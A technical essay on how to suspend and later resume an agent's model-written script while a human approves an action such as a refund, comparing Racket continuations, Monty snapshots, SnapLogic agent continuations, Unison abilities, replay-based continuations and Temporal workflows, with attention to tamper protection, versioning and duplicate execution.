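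Library code on the stack can also prevent a capture, because Racket's compiler rewrites only the programmer's own code. Suppose the script refunded a list of orders with the library function `map`, as in `map(refund, orders)`. When the first refund pauses for approval, the stack contains a frame for `map` that the compiler hasn't rewritten, so the capture fails with an "unsafe context" error. The programmer can write a replacement for `map` or mark where the library code begins and ends. With the marks, Racket keeps the library's frame in server memory and serializes the rest, which is the "two-state solution" of McCarthy's title. This saves a busy website a lot of memory but doesn't help much with approvals, because a restart still destroys the frame that records which orders remain.

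Racket also has a feature called *soft state* for data too large to save. The snapshot contains the code that computes the value instead of the value, and the resumed program runs that code if it needs the value. An agent could use soft state for a product catalog but shouldn't use it for `order.total`, because the resumed script has to use the figure that the manager approved.

### Dynamic variables in Congame

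A program can resume in the wrong context even if its snapshot contains all the right values. Kaufmann and Popa found this with Congame, the platform for economics experiments that keeps its continuations in memory.

Kaufmann and Popa recommend continuations for programs that wait for users, mainly because local variables survive the wait. In one of their examples, a step of a study tosses a coin, stores the result in a local variable, shows the participant two buttons, and compares the choice with the coin when the click arrives. In oTree, a popular framework for such experiments, one part of a study has to store its result in a global namespace for the next part to read. Kaufmann and Popa concede that oTree is better in many other respects and that they chose a comparison where it does badly.

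Their trouble came from *dynamic variables*. A program sets a dynamic variable for a block of code, and every function called from that block can read the value without receiving it as an argument. Frameworks often use them for values such as the current user, and Congame used one for the participant's position in the study.

Racket's web server runs each restored continuation in a new thread, which caused two opposite errors. In the first, a program set the variable `a` outside the captured part and `b` inside it. Kaufmann and Popa expected only `b` to be restored, but both were. In the second, a program changed a variable by direct assignment. Racket recorded the change in the old thread, so the resumed program got the earlier value. Kaufmann and Popa changed how Congame set the variable, but this also failed in some cases, so they passed the values from step to step by hand. If they built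 Congame again, they would pass an explicit context object.

The refund script could fail in the same way. Suppose one server handles complaints for several shops and stores the current shop in a dynamic variable. If the script resumes on Monday with the variable's default value, line 7 might email the customer in another shop's name. To prevent this, the script can pass the shop to `send_email` as an argument, which makes the shop part of the continuation.

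Congame also leaked memory under load, partly because a certain kind of continuation accumulated each time a participant returned from one part of a study to another. The debugger showed a growing number of continuation frames but not the lines of source that had created them. Kaufmann and Popa ask language designers for tools for inspecting continuations. A company with 300 suspended refunds would want the same tools to see what each one is waiting for.

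### A tool-calling loop is already mostly data

An agent that makes single tool calls has little to save beyond the conversation. In the conference talk *Breaking the Chain*, Benson (2025) observes that the list of messages, which the software sends to the model at every turn, already records most of what a continuation needs.

His *agent continuations*, a prototype from the software company SnapLogic, add two fields to the list. For the refund, in simplified form:

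```
{
  "messages":       [ the complaint, the order, the model's call to refund ],
  "resume_request": { "tool": "refund", "order": "A-77", "amount": 480 },
  "processed":      (empty until the manager decides)
}
```

The developer marks `refund` as a tool that needs approval. When the model requests it, the agent returns this object to the application instead of a final answer. The application shows the request to the manager, writes her decision into the object and sends it back to the agent, which continues from the tool call. No part of the agent has to run while the manager decides. Benson says most frameworks kept the agent's loop running while a person decided.

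The format also covers agents that use other agents as tools. In Benson's example, a personnel agent can send e-mail and call an account agent, which creates accounts and sets their privileges. Setting privileges requires approval. When the account agent reaches that step, it builds an object, which the personnel agent places inside its own `resume_request`. The objects can nest to any depth, like stack frames. The framework copies the question for the approver to the top-level object, so the application doesn't have to search for it.

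In the demonstration, Benson saved the object to a file, approved the request by editing the file by hand, and sent the file back. The agent then finished creating the account. The file therefore contained all the state that the example needed. Anyone who can edit such a file can approve the request, and Benson doesn't discuss any protection against that.

The messages don't determine what happens after the approval. In the refund script, the manager can read lines 6 and 7 before she decides. In a tool-calling loop, the model writes the e-mail only after it receives the receipt, and it could write something different on a second run or after the company switches to a newer model. A manager who approves a refund in such a loop approves only the refund, so the e-mail needs its own approval if it matters too.

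### Saving a script with Monty

Monty is a Python interpreter that Pydantic developed for code written by language models. CPython, the standard version of Python, offers no way to save a half-finished script. Some operating systems can save an entire process, as Kiselyov mentions, so Pydantic's claim when introducing Monty that a CPython process can't be serialized at all is too strong.

Monty can save a suspended script as data because its scripts hold no open files, sockets or threads. As Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains, whenever a script needs something from outside, the interpreter stops and passes the request to the *host*, the program that started it. At that moment all the script's state is in the interpreter's heap, which Monty can write out as bytes.

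The host takes the role of the handler. A simplified host for lines 2 to 7 of the refund script looks like this:

```
40  def advance(snap):
41      while isinstance(snap, FunctionSnapshot):
42          if snap.function_name == "refund":
43              id = new_id()
44              save(id, snap.args, snap.dump())
45              notify_reviewer(id, *snap.args)
46              return "pending"
47          result = execute(snap.function_name, snap.args)
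48          snap = snap.resume({"return_value": result})
49      return snap.output
50
51  def approve(id):
52      (order_id, amount), blob = take(id)
53      with pool.checkout() as session:
54          snap = session.load_snapshot(blob)
55          receipt = pay(order_id, amount)
56          return advance(snap.resume({"return_value": receipt}))
```

The functions `save` and `take` write an entry to a database and remove it again.

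1. On Friday the host passes the script to Monty with `feed_start`. Monty runs it as far as `read_ticket` and returns an object with the function's name, its arguments and its position in the source. Line 47 reads the ticket and line 48 resumes the script. The same happens with the order.
2. At line 5 of the script, the function's name is `refund`. Line 44 calls `dump()`, which returns the suspended program as bytes, and stores them. The interpreter's process can now end.
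3. On Monday the manager approves. Line 54 loads the bytes into a fresh session, possibly on another machine, and gets back the same suspended call.
4. Line 55 pays, and line 56 resumes the script with the receipt. Lines 6 and 7 of the script run, and `send_email` returns to the host as one more call.

Line 54 comes before line 55 for a reason. Loading can fail, and the company should find that out before it pays.

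If the reviewer refuses, the host can resume the program with a return value or an exception. Pydantic's *Suspend & Resume* recommends naming the exception by its type when the resuming process doesn't have the original exception object, as is normal when the decision comes after a weekend. But a custom error type, such as one for a cancelled refund, may be lost. According to Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*, an error from a JavaScript host arrives as a plain `RuntimeError` unless its name matches one of Monty's own exception types. A JavaScript host could return a refusal value instead.

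Every handler is host code, so the snapshot contains no handlers. The script therefore runs under Monday's refund limits after line 5, whereas the nested design stored `policy` with Friday's limits.

### What a Monty snapshot leaves behind

Host objects cause the most dangerous failure. A host can give a script access to one of the host's objects, such as a ticket, and let the script fetch some attributes only when it reads them. Monty stores the link between script and object on the host's side, and the snapshot doesn't include it. After the host loads the snapshot, reading such an attribute raises an `AttributeError`, and calling a method on the object raises a `RuntimeError`. If `ticket.customer` is such an attribute, then on Monday the host pays $480, the script resumes, and line 7 fails. The customer has the money but no e-mail, and loading the snapshot before paying would not have revealed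 the problem. The host can avoid this by copying the attributes into the script when it first hands over the ticket.

The snapshot also doesn't include mounts, which are directories that the host has made available to the script. The host has to supply the same ones again when it loads the snapshot, and Monty can't check whether it did. One type of mount keeps the script's changes in a temporary layer on top of the real files. That layer starts empty after loading, so any notes the script wrote there on Friday are gone.

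A session can have only one live suspension. The object the host receives refers to the interpreter's current state, not a copy, so a second `resume` raises an error. A saved snapshot, however, is multi-shot because the host can load the same bytes into several sessions, which Pydantic recommends for exploring alternatives. The host can therefore run the manager's e-mail preview on a second copy. But two servers could also each load and resume the refund, so the database entry has to prevent a duplicate refund.

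A snapshot can't be larger than 256 MiB. Above that, `dump()` raises an error, but the session remains suspended and the host can still resume it from memory. The refund script will never come near the limit, though a script that has read a large data file might.

Time limits work well with long waits because Monty counts only the time a script spends running and saves the total in the snapshot. A weekend spent waiting for the host doesn't count toward the limit. The limit on how many times a script may suspend is weaker, because the count resets to zero when the snapshot is loaded. A script that keeps requesting refunds would get a new allowance after every approval, so the gate should keep its own count.

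### Snapshot sizes, and snapshots that stay in memory

OpenClaw, an agent platform, can save a suspended program as data, but the program doesn't survive a restart. OpenClaw can run model-written JavaScript in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and save a snapshot of the engine's state when the code has to wait. It keeps these snapshots in the memory of its main process, with a limit of 64 suspended runs per process, and drops them at shutdown. Snapshots expire after 900 seconds by default and 86,400 seconds (one day) at most. Even with the maximum setting, a refund request suspended on Friday would expire before a manager could approve it on Monday. Suspending the program still frees the worker that was running it, which is enough when the program is waiting for a tool that takes a few minutes.

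OpenClaw's current documentation lists QuickJS as optional. The default is now a JavaScript facility that OpenClaw describes as suitable for trusted code only. As documented, suspended programs still don't survive a restart, but values that a script has explicitly committed to a session store do.

The published figures for snapshot size differ in kind, and only Kiselyov's describe particular saved programs.

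| System | Published size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kiselyov's OCaml library | 491 bytes when almost empty, about 10 kilobytes for a blog | His own examples |
| Monty | Single-digit kilobytes, with a cap of 256 MiB | Pydantic's claim, and a documented limit |
| QuickJS in OpenClaw | Up to 10 MiB by default | A documented limit |
| Small virtual machine | Gigabytes | Pydantic's claim, made in comparison with Monty |

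The order of magnitude for Monty is plausible, since the refund script holds two short records and a few lines of code. Pydantic also reports that Monty starts in 0.004 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a Docker container. The Monty figure comes from an early version that ran inside the host's process, whereas Monty now uses separate worker processes. Both timings are for starting a fresh script, not saving or loading a suspended one.

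### Checking that the snapshot is genuine

Monty doesn't authenticate snapshots. When it loads one, it checks the version, the size and some of the internal structure, but Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that a snapshot that passes these checks may still produce wrong results, crash the process or run forever. Isolating the interpreter doesn't remove the need to verify snapshots, because a restored program carries its own resource limits and can call the host.

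In the refund system, someone with write access to the database could change the address in the saved ticket. The manager would approve the refund, and line 7 would then email the order details to a stranger, because `send_email` needs no approval. A program altered to issue another refund would still stop at the gate.

To detect tampering, the deployment needs a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The host stores the tag when it saves a snapshot. Before loading the snapshot, it computes the tag again and refuses the snapshot if the two differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag. A checksum stored beside the snapshot wouldn't give this protection, because whoever changes the snapshot can compute a new checksum.

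The tag should cover more than the snapshot:

tag = MAC(key, approval identifier, operation, arguments, format version, snapshot)

If the signature covered only the snapshot, an attacker could swap two genuine snapshots, so that the manager approves a $20 refund for one ticket and the host resumes the script for another. The signature must also cover the arguments, because the host takes the amount that line 55 pays from the database entry, not from the snapshot. The key must stay with the host, out of reach of the process that runs the model's script. The script itself can then be hostile, because Pydantic's requirement concerns where the snapshot's bytes came from, not whether the code is trusted.

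This problem is more serious in Racket's web language, which can store continuations in the visitor's own browser. The language includes a component that puts a 20-byte tag in front of the data and checks it when the data comes back. According to Racket's manual, the tag doesn't hide the contents. A MAC wouldn't hide the customer's address and purchase in the refund snapshot either, so the company should also encrypt the snapshot. Checking a MAC also can't show whether a genuine snapshot has already run.

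### Loading old bytes with new software

The software that wrote a snapshot may change while the snapshot waits days for approval. Racket's web language has the strictest rule for this case, under which any change to the program, even to a single constant, makes every saved continuation fail to load. According to the manual, the rule prevents old state from being resumed in code whose meaning has changed. On an agent platform, this rule would make each deployment cancel all pending approvals unless the old version kept running beside the new one.

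A Monty snapshot contains the compiled script, so nobody can change lines 6 and 7 during the wait, but the interpreter can change. Each snapshot starts with a format version number, and any Monty release that breaks compatibility, even a patch release, uses a new one. For example, Monty 1.7.0 rejects snapshots in format 18, while newer workers that write format 18 can still load format 17. A newer release upgrades some older snapshots as it loads them. It rejects others as too old, and the host then has to run the session's code again from the start.

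If a company replaces its servers one at a time, a new server may save a refund snapshot that an old server can't load. The host should record the format version with each pending approval, send each snapshot to a worker that can load it, and keep some old workers until every approval saved in the old format is settled. Testing each new release on a stored refund snapshot would catch a loading failure before deployment.

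A successful load still doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior, because the snapshot preserves the script's code but not the interpreter's built-in functions. Pydantic gives the example of `map`, which in newer releases produces results one at a time, on demand, instead of returning a finished list, even for older scripts loaded from a snapshot. The refund script doesn't use `map`, but a script that used it to refund ten orders could load without an error on Monday and then issue its remaining refunds at a different point from the one the manager saw on Friday.

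## Moving a suspended program with Unison

Monty protects a paused script from later edits by copying the compiled script into the snapshot. Unison, an open-source functional language, instead saves a hash of each function the program will call, and that hash always refers to the same code, even if developers change the program in the meantime. Unison also has built-in effect handlers. With both features, a server could in principle capture the rest of the refund script on Friday, store it, and run it on a different machine on Monday. Unison's documentation covers most of these steps separately, but there seems to be no published example that combines them.

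### The refund gate as an ability

In Unison, an ability is a declared set of operations that a function may request, and the function's type lists its abilities in braces. The listing below uses an ability to write lines 5 to 7 of the refund script. Reading the ticket and looking up the order would add two more operations of the same kind. The listing follows the syntax in Unison's documentation, but it is an uncompiled sketch.

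```
60  type Answer = Paid Text | Refused Text
61
62  structural ability Support where
63    refund    : Text -> Nat -> Answer
64    sendEmail : Text -> Text -> ()
65
66  refundMessage : Nat -> Text -> Text
67  refundMessage amount reference =
68    use Text ++
69    "Refunded $" ++ Nat.toText amount ++ ", reference " ++ reference
70
71  finishTicket : Text -> Nat -> Text ->{Support} ()
72  finishTicket order amount customer =
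73    match Support.refund order amount with
74      Paid reference -> Support.sendEmail customer (refundMessage amount reference)
75      Refused reason -> ()
76
77  type Progress a
78    = Finished a
79    | Waiting Text Nat (Answer ->{Support} a)
80
81  gate : (Text -> Text ->{g} ()) -> Request {Support} a ->{g} Progress a
82  gate mail = cases
83    { a } -> Finished a
84    { Support.refund order amount -> k } -> Waiting order amount k
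85    { Support.sendEmail address body -> k } ->
86      mail address body
87      handle k () with gate mail
```

The type on line 63 describes a function that takes a text and a whole number and returns an `Answer`. On line 81, `g` stands for whatever abilities the real mail function needs. The server starts the script by evaluating `handle finishTicket "A-77" 480 "dana@example.com" with gate mail`.

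1. Line 73 requests the refund, and Unison passes the request to `gate`.
2. The pattern on line 84 matches and gives the gate the order number, the $480 and the continuation `k`.
3. The gate returns `Waiting "A-77" 480 k`, an ordinary value. No money has moved.
4. When the manager approves, the server pays and evaluates `handle k (Paid "R-19") with gate mail`. The script composes the message and requests `sendEmail`, lines 85 to 87 carry that out, and the result is `Finished ()`.

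*Pattern matching on ability constructors*, a page of Unison Computing's language reference, gives the rule for the type of `k`. If an operation of ability A returns a Y and the handled program returns a T, then `k` has the type `Y ->{A} T`. For the refund, `k` has the type `Answer ->{Support} ()`.

The `{Support}` in this type means that `k` still needs a handler. Unison's handlers are therefore shallow, and the programmer has to put the gate back at every resumption, as line 87 does. According to Unison Computing's *Abilities and ability handlers*, code may request an operation only inside a `handle` expression that provides its ability, so the compiler catches most omissions. It wouldn't catch one if `k` ran inside another handler for `Support`, such as one that pays immediately.

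Leaving the gate out of `k` helps with storage because it also keeps the queue of other pending refunds out of the saved continuation. Monday's server supplies its own gate when it resumes the program. Any handler between the gate and the script is still part of `k`, as in the earlier nested design.

Unison's continuations are multi-shot, meaning they can be resumed more than once, so a second click on "approve" could repeat both the payment and the e-mail unless the server removes the pending entry before it pays.

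### How Unison identifies code

Unison Computing's *The big idea* explains the hashing with a function that adds 1 to a number. The first line below is what the programmer writes, and the second is roughly what Unison hashes.

```
increment n = n + 1
(#arg1 -> #a8s6df921a8 #arg1 1)
```

Unison replaces the argument's name with a numbered placeholder and `+` with its hash. It stores the name `increment` separately, so a developer can rename the function without changing its hash. Changing the function's code changes its hash and the hash of every function that depends on it.

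Suppose that a developer rewords `refundMessage` on Saturday and updates the code that uses it. With invented hashes, the references change like this:

| | Friday | After Saturday's edit |
|---|---|---|
| The name `refundMessage` | #m1 | #m2 |
| The name `finishTicket` | #f1, which calls #m1 | #f2, which calls #m2 |
| The stored continuation | calls #m1 | calls #m1 |

On Monday, `k` still composes the message with Friday's wording. Under Racket's rule, the same edit would have made every saved continuation fail to load. Unison Computing relies on old and new versions of code coexisting in its own products. *Unison in production at Unison Computing* (Chiusano, 2024) reports that the system that runs customers' code in Unison Cloud, the company's hosting platform, uses several versions of some libraries at once to stay compatible with older clients.

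Code can't be reconstructed from its hash, so some machine has to keep #m1 until the manager answers. The hash also doesn't cover the runtime, the software that executes Unison code and implements its built-in functions. Chiusano says that building the cloud platform exposed several runtime bugs. If Unison's developers fix such a bug over a weekend, a stored program could behave differently on Monday even though its hashes are the same. However, Chiusano wrote in *Where Unison is headed* (June 2024) that the language had never had a backwards-incompatible change.

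### Sending the continuation to another machine

Unison programs start work on other machines through the `Remote` ability. Its basic operation is `forkAt`. The type below comes from SoftwareMill's *Trying out Unison, part 4*, which dates from the closed beta of Unison Cloud, so details may have changed.

```
forkAt : Location g -> '{g, Remote, Exception} t ->{Remote} Task t
```

The quotation mark stands for a delayed computation, one that doesn't run until some code asks for its result. Suppose the server that receives the manager's approval has paid the customer and wants a worker machine to do the rest:

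```
90  task = forkAt worker do
91    handle k (Paid "R-19") with gate mail
92  await task
```

1. The word `do` delays line 91, so the server doesn't run it.
2. The server sends the delayed computation as a tree of bytecode, a compact form of compiled code. The $480 and the customer's address travel as values, and functions such as `refundMessage` travel as hashes.
3. The worker compares those hashes with the code in its cache.
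4. It requests any definitions it lacks and caches them for next time. New definitions can refer to others that are also missing, so this may take several round trips.
5. The worker runs the computation, and line 92 brings the result back to the server.

Unison's co-creator Paul Chiusano gave a smaller example on the forum Hacker News in November 2025, under the name pchiusano. To have another machine compute `factorial 4`, he sends it a tree containing the hash of `factorial`, and the other machine requests the code only if it doesn't already have it.

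The result on line 92 is a `Progress` value. If the script requests a second refund while on the worker, the gate returns `Waiting` with a new continuation, which the server can file in the company's queue. If the gate instead wrote requests to a table in its own memory, the second request would stay on the worker, where nobody would look for it.

The type of a location restricts the code that runs there. According to SoftwareMill, code in Unison Cloud's closed beta could make web requests and keep some shared state, but it couldn't use `IO`, the ability for arbitrary input and output, and a program that needed it would fail to compile. This is a useful second barrier for model-written scripts, although a location that allows web requests still lets a script contact any address on the internet. Chiusano adds that, beyond shipping code, the core mechanism, a platform has to authenticate whoever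 sends a computation and restrict the operations that loaded code may use.

Automatic retries need care here. In *Spark-like datasets in Unison*, Mark and Chiusano recommend retry policies for whole computations in batch computing, such as trying again up to four times after a failure. In the listing, the server pays before line 90, so retrying the remote part can't repeat the payment, but it could send the e-mail twice.

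### Whether the continuation can wait in storage

`forkAt` needs the sender to be running so that it can supply missing code. Friday's server may no longer exist by Monday, so the company has to store the code for #m1 along with `k`, or keep that code in a code store that the new machine can reach.

Unison's documentation suggests that it can store `k`. According to *The big idea*, a program can save any value, including a function, and load it later without a hand-written encoder. According to the language reference, a continuation is always a function. Neither page mentions storing a continuation that a handler has captured, so a company should test this before depending on it, by saving `k`, ending the process, loading `k` on another machine and calling it with a receipt.

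| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A handler receives `k` as a function | Documented, with examples |
| A program stores values that contain functions | Documented; Unison Computing reports production use of serialized functions |
| A new process loads a captured `k` and calls it | Follows from the documentation, but with no published example |
| A machine fetches missing code by hash | Documented, and in production use |
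| A library runs workflows that wait for days | Planned in 2024, and not among the milestones of version 1.0 |

Chiusano's forum post describes low-level functions for this that serialize values and code, list their dependencies, and deserialize and load them while a program is running. *Unison universal serialization*, an undated set of notes by the language's designers, gives names for such functions, including `serialize`, `deserialize` and `Code.dependencies`. The notes present these as a "straw man", so the released library may use other names. With functions like these, the gate could serialize `k`, follow its dependencies until it had the code for each one, and store everything in the database entry for the refund. On Monday the server would load the code first and then `k`.

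Unison Cloud also has a transactional database for typed Unison values. `Waiting "A-77" 480 k` is such a value, so the server could presumably store it in a table directly. That would be safer than using the functions in the notes, because `Code.toValue` returns a value of any type the caller names, and the compiler could not detect a wrong type.

Unison Computing's own long-running software saves data rather than continuations. *Distributed system engineering in Unison* (Labella, 2025) describes Volturno, an engine that processes continuous streams of messages on Unison Cloud. Volturno regularly saves its position in each stream and the state of each processing stage, such as a running word count. If a machine crashes, new workers load that data and continue from the saved position. This works well because every stage repeats the same loop, so the position and state determine what happens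 next. A refund script that a model wrote on Friday has no such loop, so a builder can learn little from Volturno about whether stored continuations are reliable.

Volturno's supervisor, the thread that starts and monitors the workers, runs as a daemon. Unison Cloud restarts a daemon's thread after a crash or a new deployment, and the supervisor keeps its own state in the database. In 2024, Chiusano planned to build "resilient workflows" on daemons, such as a program that wakes every 30 days and sends each customer an invoice. A library for such workflows could also hold a refund over a weekend. Unison Computing's *Unison 1.0 is here!* lists daemons and Volturno as milestones, but not a workflow library.

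### Mutable references

A continuation can contain a reference to something that exists only in one process. The designers' notes discuss one example, the `MVar`, a box in memory that several threads can read and change. If a computation moves from machine A to machine B and back to A, it isn't obvious whether it should find its old `MVar` again. The notes describe two options, which are to fail as soon as a program tries to serialize an `MVar` or to send a dummy that fails when used. They add that it would be better if the type checker could rule the situation out.

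For an approval gate, failing at serialization is clearly better. Suppose the script counts its refunds in an `MVar` and updates the count after line 73. Serialization would fail on Friday, before the manager had spent any time on the request. If a dummy replaced the `MVar` instead, the server would store `k` without an error and pay the customer on Monday, and the script would then crash before sending the e-mail.

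Unison Cloud has a mutable reference that works across machines. Labella explains that `Remote.Ref` and `Remote.Promise` are location-aware, so when a program on one machine adds a message to a queue on another, the platform moves the message there. This is enough for a computation that moves while both machines are running, but not for one that stays suspended over a weekend, because Volturno builds in-memory queues from these references and a crash would lose their contents. The refund count should be in the database, where Volturno keeps state that has to survive a crash.

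### Old code after a fix

Suppose Saturday's edit to `refundMessage` corrected a serious mistake, such as including another customer's address. The stored continuation still calls #m1, so on Monday it sends the faulty message. Unison is designed to work this way, and SoftwareMill describes it as a benefit during upgrades because computations already in progress continue unchanged while new ones use the new code.

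A company can guard against this with a list of withdrawn hashes. Before paying, the server checks the dependencies of `k` against the list. If #m1 is on it, the server cancels the request and the agent writes a new script. Most languages couldn't support such a precise check, because their saved programs don't identify each function they use.

Another approach is to keep the faulty function out of `k`. If the script requested an operation `confirmRefund` and left the wording to the gate, Monday's gate would use the corrected wording. But the manager would then have approved a message whose text could still change. So the script should contain whatever the manager is approving and request an operation for whatever has to be current.

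Calls to outside services should go in the operations. Suppose the company's e-mail provider changes its interface on Sunday. If `k` contained the code that contacts the provider, the hash would preserve a call that no longer works. In the listing, `k` only requests `sendEmail`, and Monday's server passes in a current `mail` function.

Changes to types are easier to overlook. Suppose a developer adds a third case to `Answer` on Saturday, for a partial refund. The new `Answer` has a new hash, so Unison treats it as a different type, and Monday's server can't pass the new `Paid` to a continuation that expects the old one. Unison Computing discusses a similar case, in which two versions of an `Email` type coexist and developers write ordinary functions to convert between them. The refund server would need such a function until all of Friday's approvals were settled. Adding an operation to `Support`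 would cause the same problem, because Friday's continuation requests operations from the old ability. Monday's gate can therefore enforce new limits, but it must still handle the old requests.

### Releases in 2025 and 2026, and use with AI agents

Unison reached version 1.0 in late November 2025, and Unison Computing announced that the language, the distributed runtime and the developer workflow had stabilized. At the start of October, Chiusano (2025) had announced in *Unison Cloud* that a version customers run on their own machines was generally available. It needs only storage compatible with Amazon's S3 service, and Unison Computing doesn't see the stored data. This is a considerable advantage over a shared cloud for suspended refunds, because they contain names, addresses and purchases.

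The releases that followed mention AI agents as programmers. Unison includes a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving agents tools. Version 1.0.2 lets an agent rename, move and delete definitions in a codebase (Mark, 2026, *Unison 1.0.2 is out*). Version 1.1.0, announced on January 29, added tools for reading a project's history (Mark, 2026, *Unison 1.1.0 is here*). None of these tools holds an operation until a person approves it, and there appears to be no published case of an AI agent whose approval gate stores Unison continuations.

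A company that wanted to build one would also have to move its scripts to Unison. SoftwareMill calls the language a closed system, elegant partly because everything in it has to be written in Unison. When version 1.0 was released, the developers were still working on a way to call C libraries. According to the release announcement, a little over 1,300 people had written Unison projects. In 2024, Chiusano advised companies to list the libraries they need and decide whether they are willing to write the missing ones. An agent that now writes Python would have to write Unison instead, and the company would have to provide Unison code for its ticket system, order database and payment service before the agent's program could pause a refund for approval.

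## Rebuilding the suspended program by replay

Unlike stored Unison continuations, replay works in the languages a company already uses, because it doesn't have to capture the call stack. The system keeps a *journal*, a stored record of the results of the script's completed operations. On Monday it reruns the refund script from the top, and for each completed operation it uses the result in the journal instead of repeating the operation. The script reaches line 5 with Friday's ticket and order.

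### Continuations from exceptions and a list

Koppel, Scherer and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Capturing the Future by Replaying the Past*, showed that this method produces a genuine delimited continuation. It needs only exceptions and mutable variables, so it works in nine of the ten most popular languages in the ranking they used (all but C). They call the result a *thermometer continuation* because in their diagram the list of recorded values sticks out of the program like a thermometer.

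An approval gate built on this idea could look as follows in Python. The script issues every operation through `perform`.

```
100  def run(script, journal):
101      position = 0
102      def perform(op, args):
103          nonlocal position
104          if position == len(journal):        # no recorded result for this call
105              if op == "refund":
106                  raise Pending(args)
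107              journal.append(execute(op, args))
108          position = position + 1
109          return journal[position - 1]
110      try:
111          return script(perform)
112      except Pending as request:
113          save(script, journal, request.args)
114          notify_reviewer(request.args)
115          return "pending"
```

1. On Friday the journal is empty. `read_ticket` and `look_up_order` both reach line 107, which carries them out and records their results.
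2. `refund` reaches line 106. The exception destroys the script's stack, and line 113 saves the script's source with the two results.
3. On Monday the server pays the customer, appends the receipt to the journal and calls `run` again.
4. The first three operations take their results from the journal. The script composes the message and issues `send_email`, which has no recorded result, so line 107 sends it.

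The second run rebuilds `ticket`, `order` and `amount`, which the exception threw away.

Scripts that handle their own errors can break this listing. The earlier variant, for example, locks the order and releases the lock in a `finally` block. When it requests the refund on Friday, the journal already holds the results for the ticket, the order and the locking. The exception on line 106 triggers the `finally` block, which releases the lock through `perform`. Line 107 then records the result of the release as the fourth journal entry, where the receipt belongs, and on Monday line 5 would receive that result as its receipt. To prevent this, `perform` has to refuse every further call once it has raised `Pending`, and `run` has to treat the script as suspended even if the script catches the exception.

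Koppel and colleagues define a thermometer continuation as a pair, made up of a list of recorded values and a block of code. Running the block with that list and one more value `x` must give the same result as passing `x` to the captured continuation `C`. For line 5, the list holds the ticket and the order, and the block is the whole script:

run(script, [ticket, order, x]) = C[x]

Their argument for the simplest case, a program with a single operation, has three steps. As before, `E` is the program with a hole in place of the operation.

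```
k(y)  =  record y, then run E[op]      what replay does
      =  E[record y, then run op]      valid only if E is pure
      =  E[y]                          op returns the recorded value
```

The second step moves the recording from before the program to the point of the operation. This is harmless only if the code in between has no side effects of its own and computes the same values on every run. So everything the journal doesn't record has to be *deterministic*. Lines 4 and 6 of the refund script meet this condition, but a line that read the clock would not. Koppel and colleagues allow one exception, memoization, in which a function caches the result of a pure computation. The cache doesn't change any results, and it reduces the computation in later runs.

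### What the repeated runs cost

Suppose a script stops for approval 40 times and the system runs it from the start after each answer. The first resumption has no earlier results to read again, the second has one and the fortieth has 39:

0 + 1 + ... + 39 = (40 × 39) / 2 = 780

Rereading 780 recorded results takes very little time compared with collecting 40 approvals. But the number of rereads grows with the square of the number of pauses, so 400 pauses would require 79,800 rereads.

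Replay also repeats the script's own computation. In the paper's worst case, a program runs one long pure computation and then chooses among ten values, and replay makes it ten times slower. Similarly, if an agent's script spent a minute parsing a file and then requested ten refunds, each approval would add another minute of parsing. Making the parsing an operation avoids this, because its result then goes into the journal.

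For less extreme programs the slowdown was moderate. Koppel and colleagues timed a search for every way to place 13 queens on a 13-by-13 chessboard so that none attacks another. On a laptop, OCaml code that passed its continuations explicitly took 1.3 seconds, effect handlers in an experimental version of OCaml took 2.8 seconds, and a replay method specialized for search took 3.8 seconds. General thermometer continuations took 8.6 seconds, and a library that copies call stacks took 14.4 seconds. These programs didn't read a database or wait for a person, so the timings cover only the repeated computation.

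### The refund script in Temporal

Temporal is an engine for *durable execution*, which means running a program so that its progress survives crashes and long waits. A developer divides the program into a *workflow*, the code that decides what happens and in what order, and *activities*, the functions that have side effects. The company runs both in its own processes, called *workers*. A separate server, the Temporal Service, keeps the journal, which Temporal calls the *event history*.

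In the listing below, `activity(f, ...)` is short for Temporal's `workflow.execute_activity` with its settings.

```
120  @workflow.defn
121  class RefundTicket:
122      def __init__(self):
123          self.request_id = None
124          self.decision = None
125
126      @workflow.signal
127      def decide(self, decision):
128          if decision.request_id == self.request_id:
129              self.decision = decision
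130
131      @workflow.run
132      async def run(self, ticket_id):
133          ticket = await activity(read_ticket, ticket_id)
134          order  = await activity(look_up_order, ticket.order_id)
135          amount = order.total
136          self.request_id = str(workflow.uuid4())
137          await activity(notify_reviewer, self.request_id, order.id, amount)
138          try:
139              await workflow.wait_condition(
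140                  lambda: self.decision is not None, timeout=timedelta(days=4))
141          except asyncio.TimeoutError:
142              return "expired"
143          if not self.decision.approved:
144              return "refused"
145          receipt = await activity(refund, order.id, amount)
146          message = "Refunded $" + str(amount) + ", reference " + receipt.id
147          await activity(send_email, ticket.customer, message)
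```

1. On Friday a worker starts `run`. Line 133 produces a *command* to run `read_ticket`. The service adds the command to the event history as an event, some worker runs the activity, and the service records its result. Lines 134 and 137 work in the same way.
2. At line 139 the workflow has nothing left to do. Phillip, in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide from Temporal, explains that the worker hands its task back to the server at this point and the wait uses no computing power. The worker can take another ticket or shut down.
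3. The four-day limit is a *durable timer*. The server keeps it in its database, so it fires even if every worker has restarted in the meantime.
4. On Monday the manager clicks "approve", and the company's web page sends the workflow a *Signal*, a message to a running workflow. The service records the Signal and looks for a worker.
5. If that worker doesn't have the workflow's state in memory, it receives the event history and runs `run` from line 133. Each `activity` call returns its recorded result, and the recorded Signal runs `decide` again, so the condition on line 140 holds.
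6. Line 145 has no event yet, so a worker issues the refund for real.

An activity can run more than once if a worker crashes before reporting the result, so the refund needs an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request. The approval survives such a crash. Temporal's tutorial *Adding Durable Human-in-the-Loop to Our Research Application* explains that when a payment fails after approval, the engine retries the payment without asking the person again.

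The check on line 128 comes from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example whose workflow ignores any decision with the wrong request identifier. The refund workflow sets `decision` to `None` before it notifies anyone, so that it can't erase the approver's answer. Phillip's workflow sends the request first and then clears the variable that holds the decision. If the approver answers between those two steps, the answer is lost and the workflow keeps waiting.

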